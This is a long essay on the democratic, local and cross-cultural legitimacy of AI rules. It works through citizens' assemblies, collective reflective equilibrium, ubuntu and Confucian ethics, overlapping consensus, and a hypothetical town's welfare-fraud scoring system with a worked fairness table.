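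The stag hunt argument depends on every government preferring shared safety to winning the race. If one government would rather win, a trusted witness will only confirm to it that its rivals have slowed down. Governments might also distrust the witness. An assembly that mirrored the world's population would draw about one member in six from China, and officials in Washington might doubt that those members could speak freely. Officials in Beijing might distrust an idea that started with a Yale professor and a Taiwanese former minister.

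### Majorities, ignorance and habit

An old objection to following the public is that majorities can wrong minorities. John Stuart Mill warned that prevailing opinion, as well as bad laws, could be tyrannical. Savulescu and colleagues add that beliefs that women and people who were not white were inferior used to be widespread, in some cases almost universal. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley worries about what he calls "homogenizing democracy", which assumes that the majority already holds the true values and pushes everyone else to go along.

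Defenders of democracy can reply that it involves more than majority rule. *Democratising AI* (2023) counts constitutional protection for individuals and minorities among democratic processes, alongside elections and deliberation. A large majority of Bozeman's respondents also supported protecting minority interests. But people can easily support minorities in a questionnaire and still want investigators to start with the immigrant district. The reply works only if a court or a constitution can hold people to their general commitment when they want to make an exception. In any case, the objection is a poor reason to let experts choose Averley's cut-off, because that choice is mostly about how many honest families of every kind to trouble.

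Critics also say that the public knows too little. Ter-Minassian notes that people hear exaggerated threats and unrealistic promises about AI, and that the pace of development leaves little time for democratic debate. The usual reply is to divide the work between the public and experts. *The urban right to AI* (2026) would give residents power over a system's objectives, its constraints and the risks they will accept, and let experts choose the technical settings within those limits. Rose proposes much the same. This is Christiano's division between aims and means, and it has the same problem, because a cut-off is both a technical setting and a decision about acceptable risk.

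Deliberation answers the objection more directly, since it gives people the knowledge they lack. Ter-Minassian's main example is the French Citizens' Convention on Climate, which began in 2019. It brought together 150 people chosen by lot, who heard from experts over seven sessions and produced 149 proposals for cutting emissions. That shows ordinary people can get through a complicated brief, though the proposals' number is little evidence of their quality. The experts who teach an assembly also have some influence over its conclusions, and some participants felt steered by them, especially when the advice clashed with what the citizens wanted.

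Another worry is that people's preferences adapt to what they are used to. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fox in Aesop's fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Averley's claimants may tell a pollster that six weeks is a reasonable wait for a payment because they have never known a shorter one. Savulescu and colleagues suspect something similar in the Moral Machine results, where people tended to prefer that a driverless car stay on course. That preference might express a principle against redirecting harm onto bystanders, or just a bias towards leaving things as they are.

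Dismissing people's answers on this ground is risky, however. Many disabled people report high satisfaction with their lives, and they may know better than someone who has never been disabled and puts that satisfaction down to adaptation. Savulescu and colleagues cite research suggesting that people in general, and even doctors, are bad at guessing what their own lives with a disability would be like. Experts get used to things too, and an official who has run investigations for twenty years is hardly a neutral judge of how much an investigation upsets a family. A fairer test would be to tell claimants how quickly other cities pay and ask them again.

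### Whether elected legislatures are enough

Somebody could accept the democratic case in full and still see no need for new assemblies or surveys, since the public already elects people to make its rules. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the demand for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that this wider participation meets no real need for legitimacy, duplicates existing structures of government, uses so many resources that it leads to injustices, creates moral oversights of its own, and is the wrong response to the injustices that prompted the demand.

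Maas and Moreno Inglés set out Himmelreich's first argument in more detail. Participation takes time and money and can lead to worse-informed decisions, so it needs a justification. It could be justified if an institution coerces people, affects their lives pervasively or draws them into a system of cooperation. Himmelreich denies that AI does any of these things in a new way. He argues that it is coercive only in fields such as courts and public administration, which were already coercive before they used software.

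Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can no longer opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts depend on it, and that this is coercion in a broader sense. That sense seems too broad, because nobody can opt out of electricity or bookkeeping either, and few people think bookkeeping needs a citizens' assembly. Their argument that values enter a system during its design is more convincing. If a firm's engineers decide what "fair" means in a fraud score, they are deciding a question that earlier elections didn't settle.

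Himmelreich's objection is strong in Averley because the coercion comes from the council, which residents can vote out. *Power to the People?* (2022), which is broadly sympathetic to participation, also holds that exercises run by private actors or parallel institutions cannot replace democratic politics, especially where the law uses force. A focus group organised by the software firm would not give the council permission to investigate anyone. Elected bodies can also set aside what citizens recommend. The French president promised to submit the climate convention's proposals "without a filter", but the government's law of 2021 watered down several of the main ones. Members of the convention could fairly call that a broken promise, while a defender of parliaments might say that such decisions are parliament's job.

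Elections, however, give voters little control over any single policy. A voter has one ballot for schools, roads, taxes and the fraud score, and an unelected official may set the score's cut-off. The foreign applicants can't vote at all. *Democratising AI* adds that existing institutions can get stuck in old political quarrels and can't settle matters that reach beyond the borders of democratic countries. The Citizens' Track is meant to address these limits.

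Himmelreich would address part of this by making the administrative and executive side of government more democratic. For Averley, that might mean making the welfare office publish its cut-off and defend it to councillors every year, which would probably help applicants more than a badly attended public meeting. Where a system threatens serious harm to people who have no vote, consultation gives them a say that the council does not. *The urban right to AI* suggests spending more on consultation when the risk is greater, and notes that cities already pay for consultation on physical infrastructure.

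### Collective reflective equilibrium

Savulescu and colleagues propose a way to use public preferences without simply obeying them. They start from a method for settling moral conflicts that John Rawls outlined in 1951, now called reflective equilibrium. A person compares her judgements about particular cases with her general principles and adjusts both until they fit together. Savulescu and colleagues replace the single person's judgements with data about what the public thinks, and call the resulting four-step method collective reflective equilibrium in practice.

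1. Researchers collect the public's judgements about a specific question through surveys and, where they can, citizens' juries.
2. They screen the data. They discard answers that change with the wording, the order of the questions or a passing mood, check that participants understood the question and that the sample reflects the population, and compare what people say with what they do.
3. A group of deliberators tests the surviving preferences against competing ethical theories, principles and guidelines. It may include policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, people whom the policy affects and members of the public.
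4. The group recommends a policy, which then goes through the normal democratic process. A preference gains weight with each theory that supports it. If all or most reasonable theories reject a preference, the group drops it, however popular it is.

This method looks for a policy that people with different moral theories could all accept, whereas Rawls's method aims to find the correct theory.

In the Moral Machine experiment, people around the world preferred a driverless car to spare the young rather than the old, the third strongest of nine preferences. This preference needs careful screening because the participants were volunteers, and many were men in their twenties and thirties who might be favouring themselves. However, about 490,000 people gave details such as their age, income and religion, and none of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences. Presenting the dilemmas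 in words instead of pictures also made no difference. Age sometimes counts in decisions about organ transplants too. Savulescu and colleagues conclude that the preference is probably genuine. That may be slightly too confident, since people who enjoy moral puzzles online could differ from everyone else in ways that questions about age, income and religion would not reveal. The preference was also much weaker in the mainly Asian group of countries.

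The theories disagree about whether to favour the young. Utilitarians do, because the young have more years of well-being ahead. Contractualists ask what people would choose if they did not know who they would be. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, applies this test to a ventilator that could save either a person of 20, who would live another 60 years, or a person of 60, who would live another 20. He thinks it rational to prefer saving the younger one. Kantians hold that equal dignity rules out such comparisons, and a German government commission on driverless cars likewise prohibited any distinction by age. So most of the public and two of the three theories support the preference for the young. All three theories reject the preference for sparing women over men, which makes that a much easier case.

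Savulescu and colleagues say they have no ready method for handling a split like the one over age. They suggest that deliberators could give more weight to the theories that best capture the public's views. Savulescu later conceded that it is unclear when to revise the theory and when to revise the intuition.

### Who controls the screening

The method gives much, but not all, of the power back to experts. Checking whether an answer depends on the order of the questions takes technical skill but little moral judgement, and other researchers can repeat the check. Comparing what people say with what they do takes more moral judgement. Savulescu and colleagues give an example in which fewer than 45% of pregnant women surveyed said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down's syndrome, while over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so. They treat this as a conflict between words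 and behaviour. But women who would never end a pregnancy have less reason to take the test, so the two figures may describe different women. An analyst who used the second figure to correct the survey could discard a sincere moral view.

Deliberators have the most power when they choose which moral theories to use. They could use principles that are widespread in the population, but Savulescu and colleagues prefer theories that moral philosophers take seriously, because popular principles can be pernicious. In one survey, the public strongly preferred to save the younger of two patients even when both would live equally long afterwards. Utilitarianism doesn't support this preference, so Savulescu suggests another reason for it, that the younger patient has had less of a good life and deserves more. A deliberator who disliked the public's answer could have considered only utilitarianism and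 dismissed the preference as prejudice.

Savulescu and colleagues think a small final group is unavoidable for technically complex questions, and stress that its members should represent the public rather than follow their own intuitions. Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu (2026), in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, go further and argue that the method can produce more legitimate policy than a referendum, which records a vote but not the reasons or conditions behind it. That criticism of referendums is fair, but the losing side in a referendum can check the result by counting the ballots, while people whose preference is screened out as a bias have to trust the panel's judgment.

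In Averley, the panel would almost certainly reject residents' wish to start with the immigrant district. If residents also wanted the high cut-off, because they would rather miss some fraud than send investigators to 640 more honest households, the theories would probably give different answers and the residents' view could settle the matter. The experts would in effect hold a veto, and the public would choose among the remaining options. The council could limit that veto by publishing the grounds for exclusion before the survey and by giving welfare claimants seats on the panel that applies them.

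## The case for local communities and their moral traditions

A national majority could outvote Averley's residents on every question about their own welfare office, so saying that rules should follow the public leaves open which public. Two groups of writers would give smaller communities more control, for different reasons. Supporters of AI localism, the view that cities and regions should govern AI themselves, think that government works better close to where people use the technology. Critics of Western AI ethics think that the usual principles are based on a view of the person that much of the world does not share. Someone can accept either argument and reject the other. Averley's residents may be as individualistic as people at the OECD, and the Confucian tradition has shaped countries with well over a billion people, far more than any city council represents.

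### Governing AI close to where people use it

Stefaan Verhulst and Mona Sloane coined the term "AI localism" in 2020. Marcucci, Kalkar and Verhulst explain in *AI Localism in Practice* that it builds on New Localism, a broader idea in which cities take on problems that national policy overlooks or handles badly. Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025) set out the argument in *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, written for DemocracyNext, a foundation that promotes citizens' assemblies.

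The case for local communities begins with context, because the same system can affect people differently in different places. Suppose Averley's council has to decide whether the fraud score may use an applicant's address. If most immigrants live in one district, an address nearly reveals nationality, but in a town where immigrants live on every street, it reveals very little. The two councils could be equally committed to non-discrimination and still need different rules.

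Verhulst and Chwalisz also expect closeness to build trust, because residents can watch and influence local decisions. Global bodies mostly publish broad principles they cannot enforce, whereas Averley's council can refuse to buy the score, write conditions into the contract or switch the system off. These are good reasons for a city to govern the systems it buys and runs. They apply less well to a chatbot that residents download from a foreign company, because Averley has hardly any power over it.

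Cities can also learn from each other. Verhulst and Chwalisz count 153 examples in a database of local measures and hope that the successful ones will serve as models elsewhere. But cities would need to know which measures work. The GovLab's *How to stop our cities from being turned into AI jungles* (2022), which also supports localism, admits that there is no systematic way to assess whether local measures are effective, or even needed.

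The same concern with enforcement makes Verhulst and Chwalisz sceptical of proposals for a Global Citizens' Assembly on AI, since no global public authority could carry out its recommendations. They cite a 2022 global assembly on climate, whose declaration consisted of seven one-sentence statements, and struggle to find any concrete effect beyond the experience of taking part. They would rather spend the money on local and regional assemblies, on assemblies that feed into EU law, and on training.

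One vague declaration is weak evidence against global assemblies in general, and a narrower question might have produced a more useful answer. Local recommendations can also have no effect if the council has made no commitment to act on them. Verhulst and Chwalisz are right that an assembly needs somebody who can act on its advice. For the most dangerous systems, though, that is a reason to give a world body some power, since no city can slow down an AI company on another continent. Verhulst and Chwalisz want several levels of government to share the work, so their disagreement with supporters of a global assembly is largely about where to spend money first.

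### Local judgements about how AI should behave

Audrey Tang, who supports a global assembly, also wants communities to make many decisions themselves. In *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Tang notes that a few companies currently choose AI systems' training data, set their objectives and define good behaviour for billions of users. Tang argues that they cannot do this well for everyone, because values conflict and the right priority depends on the setting. For instance, a system that puts free expression first may make scams easier. Societies with different histories will settle such conflicts differently, so Tang concludes that alignment, the work of making AI systems act in accordance with human values and intentions, needs "countless, locally contextualized judgments".

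Tang's main example comes from Taiwan, where scammers were using advertisements with AI-generated celebrities to defraud people in 2024. The government sent 200,000 text messages asking what to do, and 447 people who mirrored the population then deliberated in groups of ten. Parliament unanimously supported new laws within months, and Tang reports that the advertisements had gone by 2025. Tang also wants communities to have AI assistants that are tuned to their own histories, dialects and norms, and rewarded in training for answers that people with opposing views find reasonable.

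Taiwan has about 23 million people, so its success supports national decisions more directly than city ones. Few people anywhere defend scam advertisements, but the Taiwanese had to decide how much control over advertising to accept in a place that values a free internet. Another society could share their dislike of fraud and accept more or less control.

### Rules that start from relationships

Critics of Western AI ethics are more concerned with what the rules contain. The principle sets in the 2019 review included autonomy far more often than solidarity. They seem to describe people who make their own decisions, control their own data, and give or refuse consent for themselves. In *Decolonizing AI Ethics*, Mhlambi and Tiribelli (2023) argue that the usual principle of autonomy misses many harms connected with colonisation. They propose relational autonomy, the view that a person's ability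 to run her own life depends on her relationships. They draw on existing moral philosophy as well as African thought, so individualists and their critics don't divide neatly by continent.

The African part of the argument comes from ubuntu, a sub-Saharan philosophy often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other people. Mhlambi (2020), in *From Rationality to Relationality*, argues that the harms of AI, especially those of automated decisions, violate this relational idea of personhood. Wright (2020), in *Research summary*, sets out the reasoning. Western thought made rationality the mark of a person, while under ubuntu people become and remain persons through how they treat their community. Ubuntu's three pillars are social progress, social harmony and human dignity. A system that breaks people down into data points and judges each person alone therefore damages both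 the individual and the community.

In BU Today's *Can an Ancient African Philosophy Save Us from AI Bias?*, Mhlambi adds that Europeans denied that Africans were rational and used this denial to justify ruling them. This history is a reason to be suspicious when powerful people decide who counts as rational, but it doesn't show that rationality is unimportant.

*Beyond the Algorithm* describes how ubuntu could change a rule in medicine. A hospital might ordinarily approve an AI tool because it identifies a patient's risk accurately and recommends a treatment that the evidence supports. Under ubuntu, the hospital would also ask whether the tool helps staff, patients and families understand each other and share responsibility. An accurate tool could still fail this test if it ignored a patient's family obligations or religious commitments. The hospital might then have to involve the family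 before acting on the recommendation.

A Confucian argument based on moral education reaches a different rule. Confucians hold that people become good by practising ritual, or *li*, which includes everyday manners and family duties as well as ceremonies. In the *Analects*, his collected sayings, Confucius complains that people think they honour their parents merely by feeding them, although they feed their dogs and horses too. To honour their parents, they must do it with respect. In *Rituals and Machines* (2019), the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong applies this tradition to the worry that people will lose moral skills as machines replace their dealings with one another.

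The usual principles would let a city replace visits to old people with a companion robot if the robot was safe, their data was protected and they consented. Under a Confucian rule, the city would also have to consider the sons and daughters, who would lose the practice of caring. It might pay for machines that lift and clean, but not for ones that replace visits. *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective* (2022) raises a similar concern about AI in elder care, because in ubuntu, too, caring for old people builds moral personhood.

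The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They complement the FAIR principles, which aim to make scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable but do not address who benefits. CARE recognises Indigenous peoples' right to set their own rules for data about their communities, lands and knowledge, and to lead decisions about access.

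Individual consent and anonymity can fail to protect a group. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood for what they understood to be diabetes research, and researchers later used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestral migrations. Removing the donors' names could not prevent the harm they complained of, because the findings were about the tribe. *Decolonizing AI Ethics and Governance* (Tiribelli, 2026) similarly argues that mainstream AI ethics fails to address harms to Indigenous peoples because it relies mainly on Western ideas of personhood.

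An ordinary consent rule might let a company train speech software on recordings of an endangered language once each speaker had signed a form. Under CARE, the community would also have to agree, and could refuse or ask for a share of the benefits. The community could then overrule a speaker who wanted the company to have her recordings, so somebody would still have to decide when her wishes should prevail.

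Mhlambi also objects to who chooses the problems AI is meant to solve. In Stanford HAI's *The Movement to Decolonize AI* (2022), he argues that better data cannot fix AI's harms while a narrow group of engineers and investors decides which systems get built. Averley's software firm offered a way to find fraud, but residents starting from their own problems might have asked for software that finds families who are entitled to income support and have never applied.

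### Different values and the right to self-government

Opponents of local rules often accuse their defenders of relativism, a word that covers more than one claim. Descriptive relativism is the empirical claim that communities have different values. Metaethical relativism is the claim that no value is valid everywhere, so an act can be right or wrong only by the standards of some community. Localists make a different claim, that communities should have the authority to govern themselves.

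Moral disagreement between societies does not by itself establish metaethical relativism. Societies have disagreed about slavery, for example, and those who defended it were wrong. The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. According to Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996), cultures often differ over which rights to put first rather than over what the rights are.

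Localists do not need to be metaethical relativists either. A resident of Averley can believe that the high cut-off is right for every city and still think that the next town's council has the right to choose the low one. Her reasons may be universal too. She may think that people should have a say in the rules they must obey, and that outsiders make mistakes about places they don't know. The two main United Nations human rights covenants, adopted in 1966, both open by declaring that *all* peoples have a right to self-determination.

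Metaethical relativism would weaken the localists' case. If no value is valid everywhere, then neither is respect for other communities' choices, and a society that admires conquest does nothing wrong by its own standards when it imposes its rules on a neighbour. Bernard Williams made this point in *Morality* (1972) against people who inferred from the variety of moral codes that nobody should interfere with other societies.

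The case for local decision-making does not require even descriptive relativism, so it still holds if surveys find that values vary less between communities than expected. The two towns that needed different rules about addresses had the same values and different housing patterns. If values do vary, communities have a further reason to decide for themselves. A localist who relies on universal reasons can also set limits on local authority. If residents deserve a say because they must obey the rule, a council that silences some of them undermines its own claim to decide.

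### Who speaks for a culture

Governments and companies may find cultural difference a convenient excuse. Wong's *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020) describes two ways a government that wants to watch its citizens could use it. The government could claim that they have never valued privacy, or that they value something that conflicts with it, such as state intervention. Supporters of human rights hope to prevent such excuses with a universal standard. But Wong thinks they have neglected cultural differences, and that a human rights approach must take cultural values into account for both philosophical and practical reasons.

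Politicians argued about local moral traditions long before AI became an issue. In 1994 Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's former prime minister, contrasted an East that valued a well-ordered society with a West that gave individuals too much licence. Kim Dae-jung, a South Korean dissident who later became president, replied that the Confucian philosopher Mencius had allowed the people to overthrow a bad ruler. The *Analects* also contains a warning that people governed by punishments learn only to avoid them, so a government would struggle to use it to justify scoring its citizens. Ubuntu is open to similar misuse. *A Report on Ubuntu* argues that after the Marikana massacre of 2012, in which police killed 34 striking miners, South Africa's ruling party could no longer plausibly claim to have founded the state on an extraordinary humanism.

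Localists can reply that rulers abuse universal values too, as colonial governments did when they claimed to bring civilisation. They can also ask whether people are free to contradict the officials who speak in their name. A citizens' assembly chosen by lot would help with that if its members could safely criticise the government. The Carnegie Council article notes that governments seldom defend violations of the most basic rights, such as freedom from slavery, on cultural grounds. Violations of privacy are easier to excuse this way, and privacy is one of the rights that AI threatens most.

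Communities also disagree among themselves about what their traditions require. Mhlambi opposes surveillance because it destroys privacy and therefore dignity, but other accounts of ubuntu put openness towards one's group ahead of individual privacy. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, concludes that ubuntu is too unclear to serve as a framework for AI as it stands, and questions whether it can represent such a varied continent. Of the five national AI strategies Yilma examined, only Benin's had a distinctly African ethical perspective, and it included ubuntu only indirectly. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) criticizes many writers for praising ubuntu without showing how it would change a decision. *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics* warns that treating ubuntu as Africa's only contribution hides much other African thought.

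The usual principles are vague too, since official documents use "privacy" for opposite policies. Ubuntu's vagueness is a reason to do more work on it, and Yilma calls on Africans to define what an African AI ethics would require. But in the meantime, a council cannot adopt "the African view" or "the Confucian view" as though everyone in the tradition agreed on it.

### Local majorities and individual rights

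Wright describes Mhlambi as holding that someone who seriously harms the community can lose the status of a person, though they can regain it. That could be dangerous in a welfare office. If fraud harms the community, an official might conclude that a fraudster, or somebody with a high score, had forfeited the right to a hearing. Thaddeus Metz offers a safer version in *Ubuntu as a Moral Theory and Human Rights in South Africa* (2011). He bases dignity on people's *capacity* for community, which they keep even when they behave badly, and argues that this can support individual rights. Oyowe (2013) questions whether ubuntu can provide a foundation for individual freedom.

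Small communities can treat their minorities harshly even without a communal philosophy. James Madison argued in *Federalist* No. 10 (1787) that a majority can form and oppress others more easily in a small society than in a large one with many competing groups. Averley fits his description if 70% of residents want investigators to start with the immigrant district. A national parliament might refuse, because that majority would be one group among many there.

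Local power can also protect minorities. Many Indigenous peoples are small minorities in their countries but majorities in their own communities, so they could be outvoted in a national vote on their data. Localists therefore have good reason to accept national or international limits on what a local majority may do, while opposing letting a national majority decide everything else. Marcucci and colleagues accept that local rules are not always good. They cite Toronto, where a plan to collect data through sensors and cameras on the waterfront drew heavy public criticism before it was cancelled in 2020. They think cities still need robust national policy.

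### The cost of many separate rules

A firm that sells its fraud score to 300 towns might have to pass 300 different tests. It could raise its prices or stop selling to the smaller towns, which are the least able to check its software. Tang acknowledges the worry about coordination costs and replies that simple tools, such as published statements of how a system should behave, speed up improvement and build trust. Such statements make a system easier to check, but they don't reduce the number of rules a firm must meet.

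Firms might also move to wherever the rules are weakest, though how easily they can do so depends on what the rules cover. If Averley regulates the scoring of its own applicants, a firm gains nothing by moving its office, because the applicants stay in Averley. If a region regulates the training of large AI models, a company can train them elsewhere and sell access from there. Strict rules sometimes spread instead, as California's limits on car emissions did when other American states adopted them, but California is a market car makers cannot ignore. Averley could get some of the same bargaining power by agreeing common tests and contract terms with other towns. Each council could then accept a neighbour's test report and still choose its own cut-off.

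## The case for shared minimum rules that each place specifies

Supporters of a shared minimum would bind every jurisdiction to a short list of requirements about values and let each decide how to carry them out and what to add. Towns divide decisions in a similar way when they accept each other's test reports but choose their own cut-offs. Averley's foreign applicants would have some protection against a hostile majority, and no committee abroad would set the city's cut-off. The list would also need less agreement than a complete code of AI ethics, because people can accept a rule without accepting each other's reasons for it.

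### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

John Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he asked how a democracy could stay stable when its citizens will always disagree about religion and how to live. He answered that they can support the same political principles for reasons drawn from their own outlooks. A religious believer might defend freedom of religion because they think God does not value forced faith, while a follower of Mill might defend it because they think people flourish when they choose their own way of life.

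Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it is too weak to win. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe often tolerated each other on those terms. In an overlapping consensus, people keep the rule even after they become stronger, because they have moral reasons of their own for it. Averley's immigrants would be much safer with a majority like that than with one that avoids discrimination only because it fears the courts.

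Rawls had a single democratic society in mind. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (1996), in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, extended the idea to the whole world. He separates a norm of conduct, such as not killing people, from the legal form that protects it and the philosophy that justifies it. Western countries usually protect such norms through individual rights. A right to life makes it wrong to kill a person, but it also gives her a part in enforcing the right and lets her, in principle, waive it. Western thinkers have often justified these rights by picturing individuals who exist before society and consent to join it.

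Critics such as Lee Kuan Yew tend to attack the legal form of human rights and the individualist philosophy behind it together. Taylor thinks countries could adopt either without the other, though he suspects both would need some changes. He also doubts that anyone must first name the underlying value. One scholar proposed "human dignity", and another objected that this was a Western term too. Taylor thinks the dispute can stay open as long as people agree on how to behave.

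People with different ethical views could support a rule that nobody may lose income support because of a computer's score unless a human official has reviewed the case. A utilitarian could support it because reviews catch mistakes, a Kantian because applicants are owed reasons, and a Confucian because officials who have to face families learn to treat them with respect. Cities could still give the rule different legal forms. One might give applicants a right to demand a review, while another might order its officials to review every case, which would also protect people who are too frightened to complain.

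### The 1947 debate

The United Nations faced this problem when a commission chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt began drafting a universal declaration of rights. UNESCO surveyed thinkers around the world to help the commission. According to the American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights*, the anthropologist Melville Herskovits wrote the association's first statement on the subject in response to that survey.

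The American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947) starts from the premise that individuals develop their personalities through their culture. It concludes that respecting individual differences requires respecting cultural differences, and that nobody is free if the group they identify with is not. Melville Herskovits, who drafted the statement, also argued that science had no method for ranking cultures and that moral standards were relative to the culture that produced them, so a declaration drawn from one culture's beliefs would suit the rest of humanity less well. He asked how the UN could write a declaration that did not reflect only the values of Western Europe and America.

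Another anthropologist, Julian Steward, replied in 1948 that respecting every culture's values would leave his colleagues unable to object to Nazi Germany. Herskovits had tried to deal with oppressive governments by appealing to the deeper values of the people they ruled, but Steward thought this exception defeated the argument. Somebody would have to decide which values were the deeper ones.

The French philosopher Jacques Maritain gave a different answer in his introduction to UNESCO's collection of replies. In a passage that Taylor quotes, Maritain is certain that his own justification of human rights is the only sound one, and equally certain that he can still agree in practice with people who believe the same of an opposing justification. He told a story about supporters of violently opposed ideologies who had drawn up a common list of rights and said they agreed on it as long as nobody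 asked them why.

The drafters of the Universal Declaration did something similar. At the urging of the Chinese delegate, P. C. Chang, they left out a phrase tracing reason and conscience to nature, and they did not mention God. In December 1948 the UN adopted the text with no votes against and eight abstentions. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote, so the vote is poor evidence of a worldwide consensus at the time. The anthropologists later came to accept the Universal Declaration. In a 1999 declaration the American Anthropological Association took it as a "base line" and called for a broader definition of human rights than the one in international law.

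Maritain shows that a list of rights need not depend on one culture's philosophy, but he doesn't answer the other half of Herskovits's complaint, that the choice of rights was not neutral. His approach can also cause problems when a rule is unclear. People usually interpret such a rule by asking what it is for, and those who agreed not to discuss their reasons may find that they agreed on less than they thought.

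### Gabriel's argument about AI

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applies overlapping consensus to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*. He begins with the fact that reasonable people hold different moral beliefs. Even if an engineer found the true moral theory, other people would have no way to be sure of it, and building it into powerful machines would impose it on them. Gabriel concludes that designers should look for principles that people could endorse as fair despite their disagreements, rather than for the one correct theory.

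Gabriel considers three ways to find such principles. Designers could look for an overlapping consensus, and human rights are his main candidate because people have defended them from within African, Islamic and Confucian thought as well as Western thought. They could use the contractualist test of asking which principles people would choose without knowing their own place in society. Or they could combine people's actual views by voting or deliberation. In *A matter of principle?* (2025), he and Geoff Keeling put more weight on fair processes for finding principles that can be justified to the people affected.

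The same reasoning fits a council rather better than a company, because human rights law was written to restrain governments, and Averley's welfare office is part of one. But human rights do not cover most of what an AI system does. For example, they may forbid the city from using religion to choose whom to investigate, but they do not set the cut-off for investigation.

### Fairness in a welfare office

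Suppose every jurisdiction must meet one requirement. Its welfare systems must treat people fairly whatever their nationality, sex or religion, and people must be able to challenge the results. Averley has chosen the high cut-off, which leads to 300 investigations a year. Foreign nationals send in 2,000 of the 10,000 applications, and the results look like this:

| | Citizens | Foreign nationals |
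|---|---|---|
| Applications | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Fraudulent applications | 120 | 80 |
| Households investigated | 160 | 140 |
| Frauds found | 48 | 42 |
| Honest households investigated | 112 | 98 |
| Share of investigations that find fraud | 30% | 30% |
| Share of honest households investigated | 1.4% | 5.1% |
| Share of frauds missed | 60% | 47.5% |

Two councillors read the table correctly but disagree about whether the system is fair. One calls it fair because visits uncover fraud at the same rate in foreign and citizen households. The other calls it unfair because an honest foreign household is more than three and a half times as likely to be visited as an honest citizen's.

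Better software would not necessarily end the argument. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) pointed out that the error rates are tied together. Let *p* be the share of a group's applications that are fraudulent, *v* the share of investigations that find fraud, and *m* the share of frauds missed. The share of honest households investigated is then

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

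For foreign nationals this gives 0.04/0.96 × 0.7/0.3 × 0.525, or 5.1%. If *p* differs between two groups while *v* and *m* are the same, honest households in the two groups must face different risks of being flagged, unless the score flags no honest households or detects no fraud. The city therefore has to choose which errors to equalise.

The city could, for instance, spread the burden on innocent people evenly by aiming to investigate 2.1% of honest households in each group, which would mean 41 foreign households and 169 citizen ones. But it would probably need a separate cut-off for each nationality, and a councillor who wants officials to ignore nationality would call that discrimination. The fraud figures could also be misleading. If investigators have looked harder at foreigners in the past, they will have found more of their frauds.

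The council must also decide which groups to compare. A score could treat citizens and foreigners alike and still lead to investigations of too many single mothers, or of too many foreign women in particular. Amsterdam faced similar choices when it tested its own welfare algorithm for fairness.

Averley could let applicants appeal their selection for investigation, or only a later refusal of payment. It could send appeals to a colleague of the official who made the decision, which would be quick, or to an independent tribunal, which would be slower but harder to pressure. A family with no savings may care most about whether the city pays them during the appeal.

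Under the shared requirement, Averley could not start with the immigrant district, however many residents wanted to, or abolish appeals. Within those limits, residents can decide a great deal according to their own values.

National governments can divide the work in a similar way. Mulligan and Bamberger (2025), in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, favour a common set of tools for assessing AI risks, with the agencies that know each field keeping the authority to decide. They warn that a rule about "risk" can leave open which values are at risk. They also warn that rights can conflict, and say a democratic process should then choose between them. Their examples come from the Biden administration, in which Mulligan served, so they are not neutral judges of its success. The arrangement was also easy to undo, as President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day back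 in office in 2025.

### UNESCO's Readiness Assessment

UNESCO designed its Readiness Assessment Methodology, published in 2023, to help countries fit its Recommendation to their own circumstances. It is a long questionnaire about a country's laws, society and culture, science and education, economy, and technical infrastructure. It covers both numbers, such as how many people have internet access, and descriptions, such as how the law protects personal data. A local expert usually gathers the answers and discusses them with officials, companies, academics and civil society groups. The result is a national report with recommendations. By 2025 UNESCO was working through the process with more than 70 countries.

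Chile was one of the first countries to finish the assessment. In May 2024 its government updated the national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress. UNESCO presents these steps as following from the assessment, but how much the assessment contributed is hard to judge, because Chile had had an AI policy since 2021 and might have revised it anyway. The process was meant to fit global principles to Chile, but the bill sorts AI systems by risk and bans the most dangerous uses, much as the EU's AI Act does. Chileans may simply have thought this a good structure. In many other countries, the assessment report is the main visible result so far.

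The questionnaire is better at showing whether a country can carry out UNESCO's values than whether its people understand those values differently. It may show a government that it has no data protection agency, but it will not show whether citizens would rather equalise the risk to honest households or the success rate of investigations. Because the questionnaire is designed for countries, Averley would get more help from UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, which examines a single system before a public body buys or uses it.

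### Whether a minimum can be firm and neutral

Critics can object that a shared minimum must be either vague or partisan. Averley's two quarrelling councillors could both accept a rule that welfare systems must be fair and still disagree about what fairness means. A rule that honest applicants of every nationality must face the same risk would settle their dispute, but only by adopting one councillor's idea of fairness. Whoever decides what the minimum contains could also gain much of the power it was supposed to leave with local communities.

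Supporters can reply that some precise rules are uncontroversial. A ban on deciding welfare claims by religion is fairly precise, and few people anywhere would defend breaking it. Supporters can also admit that minimum rules are not neutral. A ban on slavery goes against the views of slaveholders, and Rawls sought agreement only among *reasonable* outlooks. Donnelly's *The Relative Universality of Human Rights* (2007) is similarly limited in its claims. It defends the universality of human rights in international law and as an overlapping consensus, but accepts that other versions of universalism are indefensible.

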